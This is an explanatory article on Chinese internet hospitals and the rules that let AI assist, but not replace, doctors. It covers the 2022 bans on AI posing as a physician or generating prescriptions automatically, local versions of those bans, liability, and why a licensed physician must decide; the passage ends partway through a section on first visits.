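# Why AI may assist but not replace doctors in internet hospitals, and how human oversight is enforced

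## What is an internet hospital, and where does AI come in?

An internet hospital (互联网医院) is a licensed medical institution, or the online arm of a physical one, that provides consultations and prescriptions over the internet. China has the most developed system. A patient opens an app and consults a doctor, who may work in another city, by text or video. If the doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist checks the prescription and a courier can deliver it to the patient's home. With few exceptions, the patient must already have a diagnosis from a physical hospital, so the typical online visit is a follow-up consultation (复诊) for a condition such as diabetes or high blood pressure.

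AI can assist the doctor by questioning the patient before the doctor joins, summarizing old records, suggesting a diagnosis and checking a prescription for errors. Under Chinese rules, a licensed physician must still conduct the consultation and write the prescription, and a pharmacist must approve it.

### Two legal forms

Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Internet healthcare in Chinese public hospitals* how a 2014 policy confined remote diagnosis in China to licensed medical institutions. Early ventures such as the Wuzhen Internet Hospital, founded by the company WeDoctor, then combined online consultations with electronic prescriptions and links to pharmacies. Detailed regulation followed in July 2018, when the National Health Commission issued its trial measures for internet hospitals, *互联网医院管理办法（试行）*, which recognise two forms of internet hospital.

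In the simpler form, "internet hospital" is a second name on a physical hospital's licence. The hospital may build the platform itself or with a technology company, and it is legally responsible for whatever happens online. The other form is an independent institution with its own practice licence. It is legally responsible for itself, and its partners bear whatever liability their cooperation agreement assigns them. Patients can usually tell the two apart by name, which begins with the physical hospital's name in the first form and the applicant's in the second.

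An "independent" internet hospital must still rely on a physical hospital under a signed agreement. It may not offer specialties that the physical hospital lacks, and it must apply again if the partner changes. Every internet hospital must also connect to a provincial supervision platform (省级监管平台), the government system that receives its data. *中国におけるインターネット医療の法規制*, Zhou's (周) survey of Chinese law on internet medicine, describes technology companies that supply the required partner themselves by founding a physical hospital and an internet hospital at the same time.

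Internet hospitals are easily confused with two similar services. The first is online follow-up care from an ordinary hospital. Under the National Health Commission's companion measures of 2018, the *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）*, a hospital can add this service to its licence if it uses only its own registered doctors, but it must take the internet hospital name if it brings in doctors from elsewhere. The second is telemedicine, which in Chinese usage means one medical institution helping another with a patient.

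### Growth, and the pressure behind it

The number of internet hospitals has risen steeply. The National Health Commission's *Online healthcare boosts medical services, officials say* (2021) gives the early official counts. The latest count is in Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide in which lawyers at Zhong Lun cite the Commission's data.

| Date | Internet hospitals | Source |
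|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 68, of which 43 in use | Du and colleagues |
| December 2018 | about 100 | National Health Commission |
| July 2020 | 711 | Du and colleagues |
| December 2020 | more than 1,100 | National Health Commission |
| June 2021 | 1,600 | National Health Commission |
| End of 2024 | more than 3,300 | Chambers |

Covid-19 explains part of the jump, because 215 of the 711 hospitals in the July 2020 count opened early that year as part of the emergency response. Public tertiary hospitals, the top grade in the Chinese system, run or are affiliated with most of the internet hospitals in the latest count. The number of institutions is a poor guide to how much care each one provides, and Chambers notes that figures for online service volumes are not always compiled on a comparable national basis.

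The demand comes from strain on China's top-grade, or tertiary, hospitals. China recorded 10.65 billion patient visits in 2025, 510 million more than the year before, according to the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026). The commission's annual statistical bulletin, *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025), breaks down the 2024 figures by hospital grade. That year, the country's 4,111 tertiary hospitals made up less than 0.4 percent of its medical institutions but took 28.3 percent of all visits. Their visits grew by about 9 percent in a year, while visits to second-grade hospitals were flat. Tertiary hospitals filled 89.6 percent of their beds, compared with 53.6 percent at first-grade hospitals, the lowest grade.

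This has more to do with where doctors work than with how many there are. The same bulletin gives 3.61 licensed doctors and assistant doctors per 1,000 people. But skilled staff are concentrated in big cities and large hospitals, and county and village institutions are still short of them, according to *중국 병원에 들어간 AI, 의사와 치료사를 대신할까* in the Korean outlet OhmyNews. The government has been trying to move patients toward primary-level institutions, which took 52.6 percent of visits in 2025, according to official data reported by CGTN (2026), but patients who want a well-known specialist still queue.

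Duan Tao, a Shanghai obstetrician, told AFP that "waiting all morning for a three-minute appointment" is common (Malay Mail, 2026). The official average of 7.4 outpatient visits per tertiary-hospital doctor per day does not rule this out, because it includes doctors busy on the wards and does not measure appointment length. According to the bulletin, there are 0.42 pharmacists per 1,000 people, or roughly one for every eight or nine doctors, and each online prescription needs a pharmacist.

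An online follow-up saves the patient travel and waiting, but it does not by itself give the doctor more time, so hospitals and companies have turned to AI for the questions, summaries and checks around a consultation.

### The chatbot, the pharmacy and the app that joins them

A health chatbot answers questions but has no medical licence and no consulting physician (接诊医师), the doctor who takes an online consultation and must personally issue any prescription. The largest Chinese example is Afu, launched in June 2025 as AQ by Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. Ant stresses that Afu's responses are not medical diagnoses, according to People's Daily Online's *AI has finger on pulse of healthcare advances*.

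An online pharmacy needs a doctor's prescription to sell prescription drugs. Pharmacies also bring in much of the revenue in online health care. Exame's *Big techs da China entram na disputa pela saúde com IA* (2026) reported that pharmacy retail made up 83 percent of revenue at JD Health, one of the big online health companies, in the first half of 2025.

On a phone, these services can be just a few taps apart. Ant told City News Service for *Suffering Insomnia?* that Afu connects its users to more than 5,000 hospitals and about 300,000 physicians, and lets them book appointments, consult a doctor online, buy medication and claim on insurance. A user can start by asking a chatbot about insomnia, pass through a licensed medical institution, and end up paying for pills. The law treats this as more than one activity. Chambers points out that a symptom checker inside an internet hospital may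 fall under the rules for medical devices, online treatment, personal data and recommendation algorithms at the same time.

Afu's video calls, which Ant announced in November 2026, can include both an AI and a human doctor. The AI starts the call and can look at a rash through the phone's camera and ask whether it itches. A human doctor joins only if the user requests a review. Exame's *App chinês de saúde passa a responder dúvidas por videochamada com IA* (2026) found no error rate or independent clinical validation in the announcement.

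Ant's reported usage has grown quickly. In January 2026 it claimed 30 million monthly active users and more than 10 million health questions a day, according to Sing Tao Headline's *蚂蚁阿福推出半年月活跃用户3000万* (2026). By September it claimed nearly 20 million questions a day and 150 million total users, which is not comparable with the monthly figure, Exame reported. More than half of the registered users come from smaller cities. Baidu, ByteDance, iFlytek and JD Health all offer rival assistants. Questions to these apps are not medical consultations, and adding them to internet hospital visits would greatly overstate how much care doctors provide online.

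Some of the chatbots use a real doctor's name. Ant calls them AI doctor agents, and the press often calls them "digital doubles". Duan Tao built his by choosing textbooks, case studies and, to capture his tone, posts from his social media accounts. Malay Mail reported that it had 160,000 patients within half a year. One woman consulted it throughout her pregnancy and used it to settle an argument with her husband over cooking wine in food. The app had more than 1,000 such doubles by March 2026. In August, Toyo Keizai reported, Ant released a version of Afu for doctors, which gives them reference material for diagnosis and lets them create a double to answer patients at any hour. The double cannot prescribe, but because it has a licensed physician's name and manner, a patient could easily mistake its answers for the physician's own judgment.

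In an Alibaba Health survey of several hundred doctors, 93 percent said they use AI tools, up from around 70 percent a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *China's graft crackdown sends drugmakers to doctors' AI apps*. Alibaba Health sells an AI tool for doctors, and the figure does not distinguish between looking up a guideline and deciding on a treatment.

### Two kinds of software

Most of the new assistants run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. This training lets it hold a conversation, condense a case history or propose a drug. Its medical knowledge comes from the text rather than from hand-written instructions, and it can cope with a patient who rambles, misspells a drug or mentions the important symptom last. It can also produce a fluent but false statement, called a hallucination, with little in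 the wording to show the error.

A rule-based review system is an older, narrower tool. People write rules based on drug labels and clinical guidelines, and the software checks each prescription against those rules. One rule might set a maximum daily dose. Another might raise a warning when a patient on an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, also takes potassium, because the combination can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level. The same prescription always produces the same result, and a pharmacist can look up the rule behind a warning. But the system catches only problems someone has written a rule for, and only when the relevant facts are in the data.

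### One prescription, step by step

Suppose a 63-year-old woman has taken enalapril, an ACE inhibitor, since her county hospital diagnosed her with high blood pressure three years ago. Her tablets are running out, so she opens an internet hospital's app.

The hospital first has to establish who its patients and doctors are. It registers the patient, warns her of the risks of online care and obtains her consent. The National Health Commission's hospital measures also require it to verify its doctors' identities electronically. Under the same measures, the doctors must appear in the national register and have at least three years of independent clinical experience. AI can help by matching faces, a method the measures encourage for staff, but the hospital is responsible for the checks.

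The next step is the AI pre-consultation (预问诊), in which software questions the patient and summarises her answers before the doctor joins. Physical hospitals already do this on a large scale. OhmyNews, citing the Chinese press, reports that an AI at a hospital in Jinan asks patients about their symptoms, their current medicines and whether they are getting better or worse, and that the doctor can import the resulting report into the medical record. A women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou has logged more than 2.8 million uses of its AI guidance and pre-consultation service. In the present case, the woman mentions that she has started taking a supplement for leg cramps. The supplement contains potassium, but if the software leaves it out, the doctor will see nothing alarming in the summary. The 2018 measures do not mention AI, so using the summary does not reduce the doctor's responsibility.

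The consulting doctor now takes over. The National Health Commission's measures on online treatment require the doctor to have the patient's records and to confirm that a physical institution has diagnosed the condition. If the condition has changed in a way that requires an in-person examination, the doctor must end the online session and send her to a hospital. An AI tool can bring up her earlier readings or the relevant guideline, and may suggest what to ask. The doctor decides whether her blood pressure is under control, whether the supplement matters and whether enalapril is still the right drug, and is responsible for those decisions.

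If it is, the doctor issues an electronic prescription and signs it electronically. Software can warn of a drug interaction at this point, but later rules forbid it from generating prescriptions automatically (自动生成处方), as Zhou notes. Doctors may not prescribe narcotic or psychotropic drugs online.

The prescription has no effect until a pharmacist approves it after checking its indication, dose, interactions and contraindications, a step called prescription review (处方审核). A rule-based system can screen the prescription first and flag the combination of enalapril and potassium, but only if the potassium supplement mentioned in the conversation was entered in the record. The pharmacist then judges whether the warning is serious enough to send the prescription back. An internet hospital must have at least one pharmacist on duty whenever it is open, and a short-staffed hospital may use pharmacists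 from a qualified outside firm.

The hospital or a pharmacy may dispense the tablets only after this approval, and either can hire a delivery company. Whoever dispenses the tablets is responsible for doing so only with a valid prescription. AI does little at this stage beyond tracking the order. Once the tablets arrive, an app such as Afu can remind her to take them and collect readings from her blood-pressure monitor, which a doctor may want to see at the next follow-up.

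## What may AI do under China's rules, and what is reserved for doctors?

The woman renewing her enalapril may encounter software at almost every step of her online visit, and Chinese rules allow most of it. But software may not take the doctor's place or generate the prescription. Both prohibitions come from the *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）*, or detailed rules for supervising internet diagnosis and treatment, which the general offices of the National Health Commission and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued in February 2022.

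### The two prohibitions of 2022

Only three of the rules' 41 articles mention AI. Article 25 encourages provinces to use AI when they supervise internet hospitals. Articles 13 and 21 restrict how the hospitals may use it.

Article 13 requires doctors to pass a real-name check before taking a consultation, to ensure that they provide the care themselves. "Other people, AI software and the like" may not pose as the doctor or provide diagnosis and treatment in the doctor's place. The rule therefore applies to software as well as to a human assistant who answers patients from a doctor's account. A chatbot that signs its messages with a doctor's name is posing as the doctor, even if its advice is sound. Openly labelling a chatbot as software does not permit it to diagnose the hospital's patients by itself, because it would still be taking the doctor's place.

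Article 21 requires the consulting physician to issue the prescription personally and strictly prohibits "using AI and the like to generate prescriptions automatically" (使用人工智能等自动生成处方). Because of the words "and the like", the ban does not depend on the technology. It would cover a simple program that matches each diagnosis to a standard drug as well as an LLM. The article also forbids anyone to supply drugs before the doctor has issued the prescription.

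The ban on supplying drugs before they are prescribed is relevant to AI because an app that has already sold a drug needs a prescription to cover the sale, and software can write one in seconds. In a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, *解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》* (2022), Gu, Li and You write that both AI-generated prescriptions and sales made before a prescription was issued had already occurred in practice.

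The same lawyers compared the final rules with a public draft from October 2021. The draft required doctors to "take" the consultation (接诊) themselves. The final text requires them to personally provide the "diagnosis and treatment service" (诊疗服务), which the lawyers read as covering every stage, including diagnosis and prescribing. Under the draft wording, a hospital could have argued that a doctor complied by opening the session and leaving the rest to software.

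Under Article 18, the consulting doctor also judges whether a case qualifies as a follow-up. Software can find a patient's earlier discharge summary, but a doctor must decide whether the current complaint is the same illness.

The 2022 text explicitly bars AI from prescribing, but prescribing was already reserved for doctors. Gu and colleagues argue that Article 21 adds nothing to China's existing prescription rules. In a physical hospital, too, AI can serve only as a reference for the doctor and cannot prescribe on the doctor's behalf. Shu Ting, a principal drafter who works on medical information systems at a research institute under the Commission, took the same view. Shu told Yao (姚) of the newspaper Health News that every law and standard for hospitals applies equally online, and that a new technology is no reason to break the profession's rules.

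The rules do not define AI or automatic generation. They also do not mention suggestions, summaries or drafts, which most of the software in use today produces.

### A low-ranking document, still on "trial"

In China's legal hierarchy, the national legislature's laws rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations and then by departmental rules (规章), which a ministry issues by numbered decree. Normative documents (规范性文件) rank lowest. They are the notices and opinions through which ministries direct the offices beneath them. The 2022 rules are normative documents, because two general offices issued them as an attachment to a notice.

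The legal rank of the 2022 rules affects how breaches are punished. The health penalty procedure, which the National Health Commission (2025) issued as Decree No. 13, applies to people and organisations that break "laws, regulations and rules". The 2022 rules are a notice, which falls into none of these categories, so Article 35 contains no fines of its own and refers offenders to higher-ranking texts, including the Physicians Law and the regulations on medical institutions. An inspector who finds software writing prescriptions would have to show a breach of one of those texts, using Articles 13 and 21 of the 2022 rules as evidence of what the ministry expects.

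A hospital would still be unwise to treat the rules as advice. An independent internet hospital must have its licence verified every year by the same health authorities that the notice instructs. Article 11 requires these authorities to set up a way to remove providers from online care. Article 39 requires each province to write its own implementing measures. Fujian's health commission did so in February 2024 and listed the 2022 rules among its legal grounds.

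The 2022 rules are labelled "trial" (试行), but Article 41 puts them into force from the day of issue with no end date. They define no trial period and are not a pilot that only some hospitals have joined. The National Health Commission's 2018 measures on online treatment have the same label, and Fujian was still citing them as law in force six years later. The label is best understood to mean that the ministries expect to revise the text once they have seen how it works in practice. The two big national policy documents on medical AI that followed, in 2024 and 2025, left Articles 13 and 21 unchanged.

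### Beijing and Hunan repeat the ban

Twice since 2022, news outlets have reported a local ban on AI prescriptions as if it were new.

The first report came from Beijing, where the city's health commission published a draft on online medical services on 21 August 2023 and invited comments until 16 September. According to China Daily's *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions* (2023), the draft would ban AI-generated prescriptions, the supply of medicine before a prescription, and the compiling of prescription statistics for commercial purposes. It is unclear whether the city ever adopted the draft, but Article 21 of the national rules already banned all three practices nationwide.

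Journalists gave different accounts of whether the draft would let AI write prescriptions. The China Project's *Beijing issues draft rules for AI prescriptions and telemedicine* (2023) reported that AI would not be allowed to prescribe "without human supervision", which would let software write a prescription if a doctor supervised it. Zhang (2023), in *Beijing to Toughen Rules on Online Diagnosis and Treatment, Ban AI-Generated Prescriptions*, reported that doctors must write prescriptions themselves and that a pharmacist must examine each one before the patient receives it. Zhang's account is much closer to the national text, which requires the doctor to issue the prescription "personally" (本人) and does not mention supervision as an alternative.

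Hunan followed in February 2025. Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* attributed the ban to the province's "health authorities". Zou (2025), in *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines*, used the same phrase in the opening line but then named the issuer as the Hunan Healthcare Security Administration. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025) also names this agency, which runs public medical insurance. A separate body, the health commission, licenses hospitals and doctors.

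Because of the agency's role, the notice is about managing retail pharmacies that take public insurance. It covers internet hospitals because they write many of the prescriptions those pharmacies fill. The sentence on AI repeats Article 21 almost word for word, and the notice requires internet hospitals to follow the 2022 national rules strictly. Doctors at Hunan's internet hospitals had therefore been under the same prohibition for three years.

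The notice also requires internet hospitals to connect to the province's electronic prescription centre for medical insurance. Every electronic prescription must come from a doctor certified under the insurance system, who must consult thoroughly with the patient or the family before prescribing. A pharmacist at the hospital checks the prescription, and another checks it at the shop. Unlike a health ministry, an insurer can enforce conditions like these by refusing to pay.

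The notice drew attention because it came in the same month that hospitals across China were installing DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM. Zou names three in Hunan. At the People's Hospital of Hunan Province, an average of 1,237 medical staff used it each day, often to interpret test results or get guidance on medication. The notice did not forbid any of this. He Qing, vice-president of Hunan Chest Hospital, told Zou that AI "can only offer suggestions" and "doctors make the final call," which is in line with the national documents.

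### The same ministries want more AI

The Commission banned automatic prescriptions, but it is also the main promoter of AI in Chinese hospitals. Its 2024 guide, *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, lists 84 uses, including reading scans, growing medicinal herbs and finding hospital parking. The guide is titled a "reference", so it creates no rights or duties, but it is the best official evidence of what the Commission regards as normal use.

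The guide's clinical entries repeatedly use the word 辅助, "assist". For common cancers, diabetes, high blood pressure and other diseases, the National Health Commission describes software that recommends a treatment plan and "assists doctors in carrying out standardised diagnosis and treatment". A tool for general practitioners at primary-level clinics does more of the doctor's work, using the patient's complaint, history and test results to suggest a diagnosis, the alternatives to rule out, the next tests, the drugs and whether to refer. The guide does describe software replacing people in an entry on helping patients find their way around a hospital, but those people are reception guides and customer-service staff.

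The guide's entry on AI pre-consultation narrows the 2022 rules in practice. The machine questions the patient before the doctor does, which is meant to leave the doctor more time to talk with the patient. Gu and colleagues read Article 13 as keeping AI from replacing the doctor at any stage of care. Taking a history is a stage of care, so on a strict reading the machine's questions would already break the rule, but the ministry plainly does not read it that way.

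The guide also promotes using an LLM to automatically generate (自动生成) outpatient records, admission notes and discharge summaries. Article 21 uses the same term when it bans software from automatically generating prescriptions. The guide's entries on medicines include no automatic generation. They describe software that warns of interactions, reminds the doctor of a drug's properties, checks the prescription alongside a pharmacist and offers "decision suggestions" on medication.

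Some entries are harder to reconcile with the rules. The guide proposes that discharged patients could put questions online to an expert "or the expert's digital double", and that people in distress could talk to a double of a mental-health expert at any hour. These doubles resemble the doctor doubles on Ant's app Afu. If a double explains how to care for a wound, it is giving health education, which the 2022 rules do not cover. If it tells a patient to stop taking a drug, it is probably providing treatment in the doctor's place, under the doctor's name and face. The guide does not specify where health education ends and treatment begins. Similarly, an entry on chronic disease describes software that draws up a personal plan for the patient, including a "medication plan" (用药计划), without mentioning a doctor. The phrase may mean only a timetable for tablets that a doctor has already prescribed.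 But an app that chose the tablets would be generating a prescription, even if the result were called a plan.

In late 2025 the policy acquired deadlines. The Commission and four other authorities, responsible for economic planning, industry and information technology, traditional Chinese medicine, and disease control, signed joint opinions on "AI plus health care" dated 20 October. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) reported their release on 4 November. The opinions list 24 areas of work and set two dates:

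| By | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Wide use of AI assistance in primary-level diagnosis and treatment, in specialist decisions and in patient services; a set of specialist medical models and AI agents |
| 2030 | AI assistance in nearly all primary-level diagnosis and treatment; general use of AI for reading scans and supporting clinical decisions in hospitals of the second grade and above |

Primary-level care includes village clinics, so the ministries want almost every doctor in the country who treats common illnesses to have an AI assistant by 2030.

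The opinions describe AI as a tool for helping doctors. The National Health Commission and its partners want tools that "provide primary-level doctors" with assisted diagnosis and prescription checks, and tools for difficult diseases that "improve the diagnostic ability of specialist doctors". Yet the opinions never state that a doctor must make the decision, and they neither repeat nor lift the ban on automatic prescriptions. Because the document is meant to promote AI, this silence is weak evidence that policy has changed. The opinions also don't outrank Article 21, since they and the 2022 rules both come from general offices. The commission and its partners also promise a graded management system, with standards for AI products based on their users, purpose and risk. Those standards could include a definition of automatic generation.

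The plainest statement about who decides is in ethics guidance for research on AI in medical imaging, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology announced in August 2026. The guidance came from a national medical ethics subcommittee, according to UNB's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI use in medical imaging*. It defines such AI as technology used mainly to assist doctors in diagnosis and treatment decisions, and to inform the decisions that doctors and patients make together. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that, under the guidance, AI may not give the final diagnosis and the doctor keeps the last word. The guidance also forbids researchers to exaggerate what their models can do. It is written for people who develop and test imaging software, so it does not directly apply to online prescribing. But it extends to diagnosis the principle that doctors decide,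 which the 2022 rules spell out most fully for prescribing.

### Five ways to write one prescription

The rules are clear about the extreme cases but vague about those in between. Suppose the woman with high blood pressure has reached her consulting physician, and the hospital has given that physician an LLM. The LLM could be involved in her prescription in at least five ways.

| What the software does | What the doctor does | Do the rules allow it? |
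|---|---|---|
| Looks up the maximum dose of enalapril | Chooses the drug and writes the prescription | Yes |
| Lists three suitable drugs in order of preference | Chooses one and writes the prescription | Yes, judging by the 2024 guide |
| Fills in the drug, dose and duration | Edits the form and signs it | Unclear |
| Fills in the drug, dose and duration | Approves the form with one click | Doubtful, and a clear breach if the doctor has not assessed the patient |
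| Generates and issues the prescription | Nothing | No |

Looking up a dose is not a problem. Doctors have long used reference books, and under the guide, software should show them drug information as they prescribe.

If software issues a prescription without a doctor's involvement, it replaces the doctor, contrary to Article 13, and generates a prescription automatically, contrary to Article 21. Adding a doctor's electronic signature without the doctor's involvement would make the breach worse, because the software would then also be impersonating the doctor. A doctor's signature after the drug is delivered does not cure the breach, because the patient received the drug before the prescription existed.

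The ranked list depends on reading the 2022 rules and the guide together. The rules do not mention suggestions, but in the guide the ministry tells developers to build tools that recommend drugs to doctors, and it would be odd for the ministry to promote what it had banned. The guide describes these tools in physical clinics, which leaves some doubt about internet hospitals, but Shu's principle that the rules for physical hospitals apply equally online removes most of that doubt.

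A list can still be so specific that it leaves the doctor little to do. For traditional Chinese medicine, the guide describes software that recommends a complete plan with a consistent diagnosis, treatment principle, formula and herbs. The formula and its herbs make up most of a prescription. If the software offers one plan instead of three and adds the quantities, its "suggestion" differs from a pre-filled form only in that somebody has to copy it across.

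The pre-filled form is the hardest case. Article 21's wording supports a ban, because it says that the doctor must "issue" (开具) the prescription and that AI may not "generate" (生成) it. If generating meant only issuing without a doctor, the second half of the sentence would repeat the first, so the rule seems to cover producing the text itself. The guide also supports a ban, since it endorses automatically generated medical records but contains no similar endorsement for prescriptions.

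The word "automatically" is an argument against reading the rule as a ban on AI-drafted prescriptions. A form that a doctor reads, corrects and signs is arguably the doctor's own work, even if software saved some typing. In the abuse that the lawyers at Han Kun describe, software did the prescribing. A strict reading would also cover more than anyone probably intended. Because the rule covers AI "and the like", it would ban even a button that copies a patient's last prescription into a new form, though follow-up consultations often end with the same drug at the same dose.

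The strict reading fits the wording slightly better, though the lenient one fits the purpose. A cautious hospital would let the software show its suggestion beside the form and leave the drug, dose and duration blank until the doctor enters them. This takes the doctor a few seconds and removes the legal doubt.

With one-click approval, compliance depends on what the doctor did before clicking. Suppose one doctor approves the woman's enalapril form after reading her records, asking about her blood pressure and hearing about the potassium supplement she takes for leg cramps, while another approves the same form without reading anything. The second doctor's click is a nominal review, meaning approval by a qualified person who has not examined the case, and it is hard to call that issuing a prescription personally. It also breaks Article 18, because nobody has judged whether the woman's condition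 still qualifies for online care. In Hunan it would also break the insurance agency's requirement of a thorough consultation. But it might pass under The China Project's version of the Beijing draft, since a human was in some sense supervising.

The first doctor's click is no worse than the edited form, and may be better than a careless edit. The rules provide no way to tell the two clicks apart. They set no minimum time for a consultation and do not specify what a doctor must read or change before signing, so an inspector would have to infer the difference from the record of the conversation. Article 40 makes the Commission responsible for interpreting the rules, and the Commission could resolve much of the uncertainty by defining "personally issue" and "automatically generate".

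## Why must a licensed physician make the decision?

The 2022 rules reserve the decision for the consulting physician but do not explain why. Four reasons come from Chinese law and from the doctors and officials who defend the ban on AI prescriptions. First, someone must be responsible for mistakes. Second, an online visit lacks information that a physical examination would provide. Third, patients with the same diagnosis may need different treatment. Fourth, a company that sells drugs has a financial interest in what is prescribed.

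### Someone has to answer for a mistake

After Hunan repeated the ban in 2025, Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, defended it in the Global Times article *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025). He argued that if AI could generate prescriptions, it would be hard to decide who was accountable when a patient was harmed. In his view, reserving prescriptions for doctors makes responsibility clear and doctors more careful. He also argued that an "AI doctor" cannot have the right to prescribe because it is a machine, but this only restates the present law.

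The National People's Congress' *Medical Practitioners Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), usually called the Physicians Law, holds doctors personally accountable. They must pass a licensing examination and register with a health authority before they can practise. They then face regular assessments, and those who fail must stop work for three to six months and retrain. Serious misconduct can end a doctor's career or lead to prosecution. These penalties depend on the doctor having an income, a reputation and liberty to lose. A company can withdraw a faulty AI model, but the threat of withdrawal does not make the model less likely to make mistakes.

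Article 24 of the same law requires doctors to examine patients "in person" when they provide treatment or sign medical certificates. Taiwanese law imposes a similar duty of personal examination, and Huang (2026) asks in *The Legality of Online Medical Consultation* whether AI could ever meet it without being a natural person. On the mainland, the duty falls on registered practitioners, so software cannot perform it for them.

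Compensation works differently from discipline because a Chinese patient normally claims against the hospital, not the doctor. This weakens the common argument that a doctor can be sued and software cannot. Under Article 1218 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), the medical institution pays if it or its medical staff were at fault. Article 1191 lets an employer recover the money only from an employee who acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

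| Party | What it may have to answer for | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Professional misconduct, through discipline or prosecution; repayment to an employer after intent or gross negligence | Physicians Law, Articles 55–58 and 63; Civil Code, Article 1191 |
| Hospital | Harm caused by its own or its staff's fault; harm from a defective medical device, with a right to recover the cost from the manufacturer | Civil Code, Articles 1218 and 1223; 2022 rules, Article 34 |
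| Platform company | Its share under the cooperation agreement and the law | 2022 rules, Article 34 |
| AI developer | Harm from a defective product, if the software counts as one | Civil Code, Articles 1202–1207 and 1223 |

Article 34 of the 2022 rules divides responsibility among internet hospitals, physical hospitals and their partners as the 2018 measures did. Yu (2019), in *Internet + Healthcare*, considered this division one of the main advances of the 2018 measures. Articles 35 and 36 refer misconduct, medical accidents and disputes to the laws that already govern physical hospitals.

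None of the three articles mentions AI developers. A developer becomes involved either as a partner under a signed agreement or as a product manufacturer. The agreement can settle which company ultimately bears a loss, but the patient did not sign it and can still claim from the hospital.

Is the doctor then answerable for errors she could not have seen? Software might harm the woman renewing her enalapril in at least two ways.

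In the first, the AI pre-consultation omits the patient's potassium supplement from its summary. The doctor relies on the summary and renews the drug without asking her any questions, and her blood potassium rises to a dangerous level. Article 1221 of the Civil Code measures care against the "then current appropriate medical level". Asking a patient on an ACE inhibitor what else she takes is ordinary care, so the doctor could have discovered the omission. A court could reasonably find the doctor at fault, in which case the hospital would pay damages.

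In the second case, the software files another patient's blood test under the woman's name. The result looks normal and nothing else in her record contradicts it. No sensible question would have exposed the mistake, so the doctor is probably not at fault. Her better claim is that the software was defective. Article 1223 lets her bring that claim against either the manufacturer or the hospital, which can then recover the money from the manufacturer.

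On paper, then, a doctor does not pay for an error that the doctor could not see, but this protection is less secure in practice. The Civil Code does not mention AI, and its provisions on defective devices use the term "medical instrument". That term plausibly covers software registered as a medical device, but less easily covers a general-purpose LLM that a hospital has installed itself. The patient must also show a defect, which may be difficult because an LLM that gives bad advice to one patient and good advice to most may be working as its developer intended. The doctor's signature is on the prescription, whereas the evidence of a software fault may be on the developer's servers.

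Zhao (2026), of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, also writes in *White Paper on AI Healthcare Governance* that liability now extends beyond the doctor to data providers and developers, and that blurred lines over who is responsible for what could leave a legal vacuum. Zhao still wants humans to make the final decision.

Hospitals have their own reason to insist that doctors actually make the decision. Under Article 1222, a hospital is presumed to be at fault if it broke laws, regulations, rules or guidelines on diagnosis and treatment. A doctor who approves a prescription without examining the case breaks Article 24 of the Physicians Law, so a nominal review could leave the hospital having to prove it was not at fault. A breach of the 2022 rules alone is less certain to have this effect because of their low legal rank, although a court might treat them as guidelines.

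A critic could accept all this and still ask why the accountable party must be a doctor. A developer usually has more money than a doctor, can buy insurance, and can correct an error in every copy of its software at once. Chinese hospitals must already join a liability insurance scheme or set up a risk fund, so compensation does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Lawmakers could make the developer pay for every harmful prescription, whether or not anyone was at fault.

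That would solve the problem of compensation, perhaps better than the present law does, but it would not replace discipline. A doctor who harms one patient through carelessness may lose the right to treat others, while a company with millions of users can treat occasional damages as a business cost. Lawmakers could address this too, by making a developer's licence depend on its safety record. Accountability therefore justifies requiring a doctor under current law, but it does not rule out a different law that could work.

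### What a screen leaves out

A doctor on a video call cannot press on a painful abdomen, listen to the lungs or see how a patient walks into the room, so much of the diagnosis depends on the patient's own account. Wang Lixiang, a former head of emergency medicine at a military hospital in Beijing, told Global Times that people without medical training cannot describe an illness accurately, and that an AI working alone would therefore probably misjudge it.

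China's main answer is to restrict online care to follow-up visits, where somebody has already examined the patient and the online doctor can build on the result. The National Health Commission introduced this restriction in its 2018 measures, which also allow online services from a family doctor the patient has signed up with. The restriction also has a basis in Article 30 of the national Physicians Law, which refers to online "return visits for some common diseases and chronic diseases".

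Article 18 of the 2022 rules requires the patient to supply a medical record with a clear diagnosis, such as an outpatient record, a discharge summary or a diagnosis certificate. The consulting physician keeps the record and judges whether the visit qualifies as a follow-up. The hospital must define in advance when an online consultation has to end. The consultation must end if the patient's condition changes, if the visit turns out to be a first visit, or if the case is unsuitable for any other reason.

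Suppose the woman on enalapril has the required documents but mentions that her lips swelled up last night. Swelling of the face or throat is a rare and sometimes dangerous reaction to ACE inhibitors such as enalapril, and it can appear after years of treatment. Her earlier diagnosis is still correct, so a check for only a valid diagnosis certificate would let the consultation continue, but the doctor can no longer treat it as a routine renewal.

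This reason also applies to human doctors in an internet hospital, who see patients through the same screen. Software may collect more information than a doctor, since it can ask thirty questions without keeping the next patient waiting and can process months of results from a home blood-pressure monitor. If a case requires a physical examination, such as pressing on the abdomen, neither a doctor nor an LLM should handle it online.

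Article 18 restricts human doctors, which largely supports the view that missing information is mainly a reason to limit online care, whoever provides it. The doctor's remaining advantage is recognising what is missing. Someone who has examined hundreds of patients in person has some idea of what an examination would show, and may notice that a patient's story does not fit the diagnosis on file. Developers can also train software to refer such patients, so the size of this advantage depends on how well AI performs.

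### Beijing opens first visits to selected doctors

Before the 2022 rules came out, officials considered allowing first visits online and decided against it. Several experts told Yao that the idea was still technically controversial. The case was strongest in dermatology, because a photograph shows much of the problem. Even there, some leading specialists objected because a skin change can come from disease in an internal organ, which the photograph does not show.

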